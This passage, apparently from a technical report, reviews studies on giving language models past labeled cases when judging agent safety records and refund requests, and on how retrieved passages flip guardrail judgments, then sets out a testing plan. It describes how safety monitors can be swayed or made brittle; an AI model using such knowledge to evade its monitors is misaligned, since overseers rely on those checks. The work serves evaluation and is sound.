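*AgentAuditor* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reported a much more favorable result on a different task, in which language models read records of an agent's actions and judged whether its behavior was safe. The system stores a small number of past records, each with a correct label and a written explanation of that label. For each new record, it shows the model the three most relevant stored ones. The table gives the accuracy of Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking on one collection of 564 records, with 24 records in the store.

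| Past cases shown | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 81.2% |
| The three most relevant | 96.1% |
| The fourth to sixth most relevant | 91.3% |
| Three chosen at random | 82.8% |
| The three most relevant, without explanations | 83.3% |

Poorly matched cases still helped. Stored cases from a different collection raised accuracy on a set of safety records from 67.8 to 86.1 percent, compared with 90.9 percent for cases from the same collection. The evidence that random cases help is weak, because the gain was 1.6 points, or about nine records.

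Most of the benefit seems to come from the explanations, since the same cases without them raised accuracy by only about two points. When a third of the labels were wrong, the system still did slightly better with past cases than without them, but when half were wrong, it did worse.

Past cases served different purposes in the two studies, so the results don't contradict each other. The refund models already had written rules, so past decisions added little they needed. A model judging safety has to work out what human reviewers would count as unsafe, and labeled examples can show it their standard. Luo and colleagues tested this by labeling the ambiguous records once strictly and once leniently. GPT-4.1's F1 score differed between the two versions by 8 points without past cases and by 5 points with them. *Case Law Grounding* (2023) also used past decisions to guide judgment where written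 principles are vague or conflict. Yao and colleagues report that this worked better than general rules in most of the communities it covered.

The cases also differed. *AgentAuditor* stores varied examples with reasons, whereas the approval study showed three near-copies with only the decision or no decision. The safety records included clear dangers that a model had overlooked, while the refund requests were all chosen because a model wavered on them. The safety tests also used older models, which may have had more room to improve. No study has yet tested these explanations by changing one difference at a time.

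Past cases are most likely to help the shop with questions that its written policy leaves open, such as how much damage counts as normal wear.

### Keep the alarm separate and test the display

The shop should compute the alarm in separate software before the deciding model sees any past cases, so that the model's reaction to them can't change the precedent distance or cancel the stop. It should also keep retrieved text out of the second check unless a test shows that the text helps. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025), five models judged whether users' requests were harmful, with and without harmless Wikipedia passages that were unrelated or loosely related. Adding the most relevant passages changed 11 percent of the judgments on average, and 72 percent of those changes made a correct judgment wrong.

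Whether to show past cases to the deciding model is then a separate question, which the shop can test on requests whose correct decisions staff have already confirmed. It should run the same requests in four ways:

- with no past cases
- with past cases and their decisions
- with past cases but no decisions
- with past cases, their decisions and a written reason for each

The shop should separately count the mistakes that past cases correct and the mistakes they cause, because a small change in the average can hide many of both. In the approval study, changing the second set's recorded decisions to "approve" barely moved Opus's average, but it raised approval for 11 requests and lowered it for 20. Suppose past cases correct 50 mistakes in 1,000 requests and cause 20. Accuracy improves by three percentage points, but the shop may still lose money if the mistakes they cause are mostly large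 double payments.

It should report close calls separately and compare requests that have near precedents with those that don't. It should also deliberately reverse some stored decisions in a copy of the library to see how far a wrong record can spread. The results apply only to the model tested, so the shop needs to repeat the test whenever it changes the model. For example, moving from Claude Haiku 5.5 to Claude Opus 5.5 would remove most of the influence of recorded decisions but could increase the influence of the facts.
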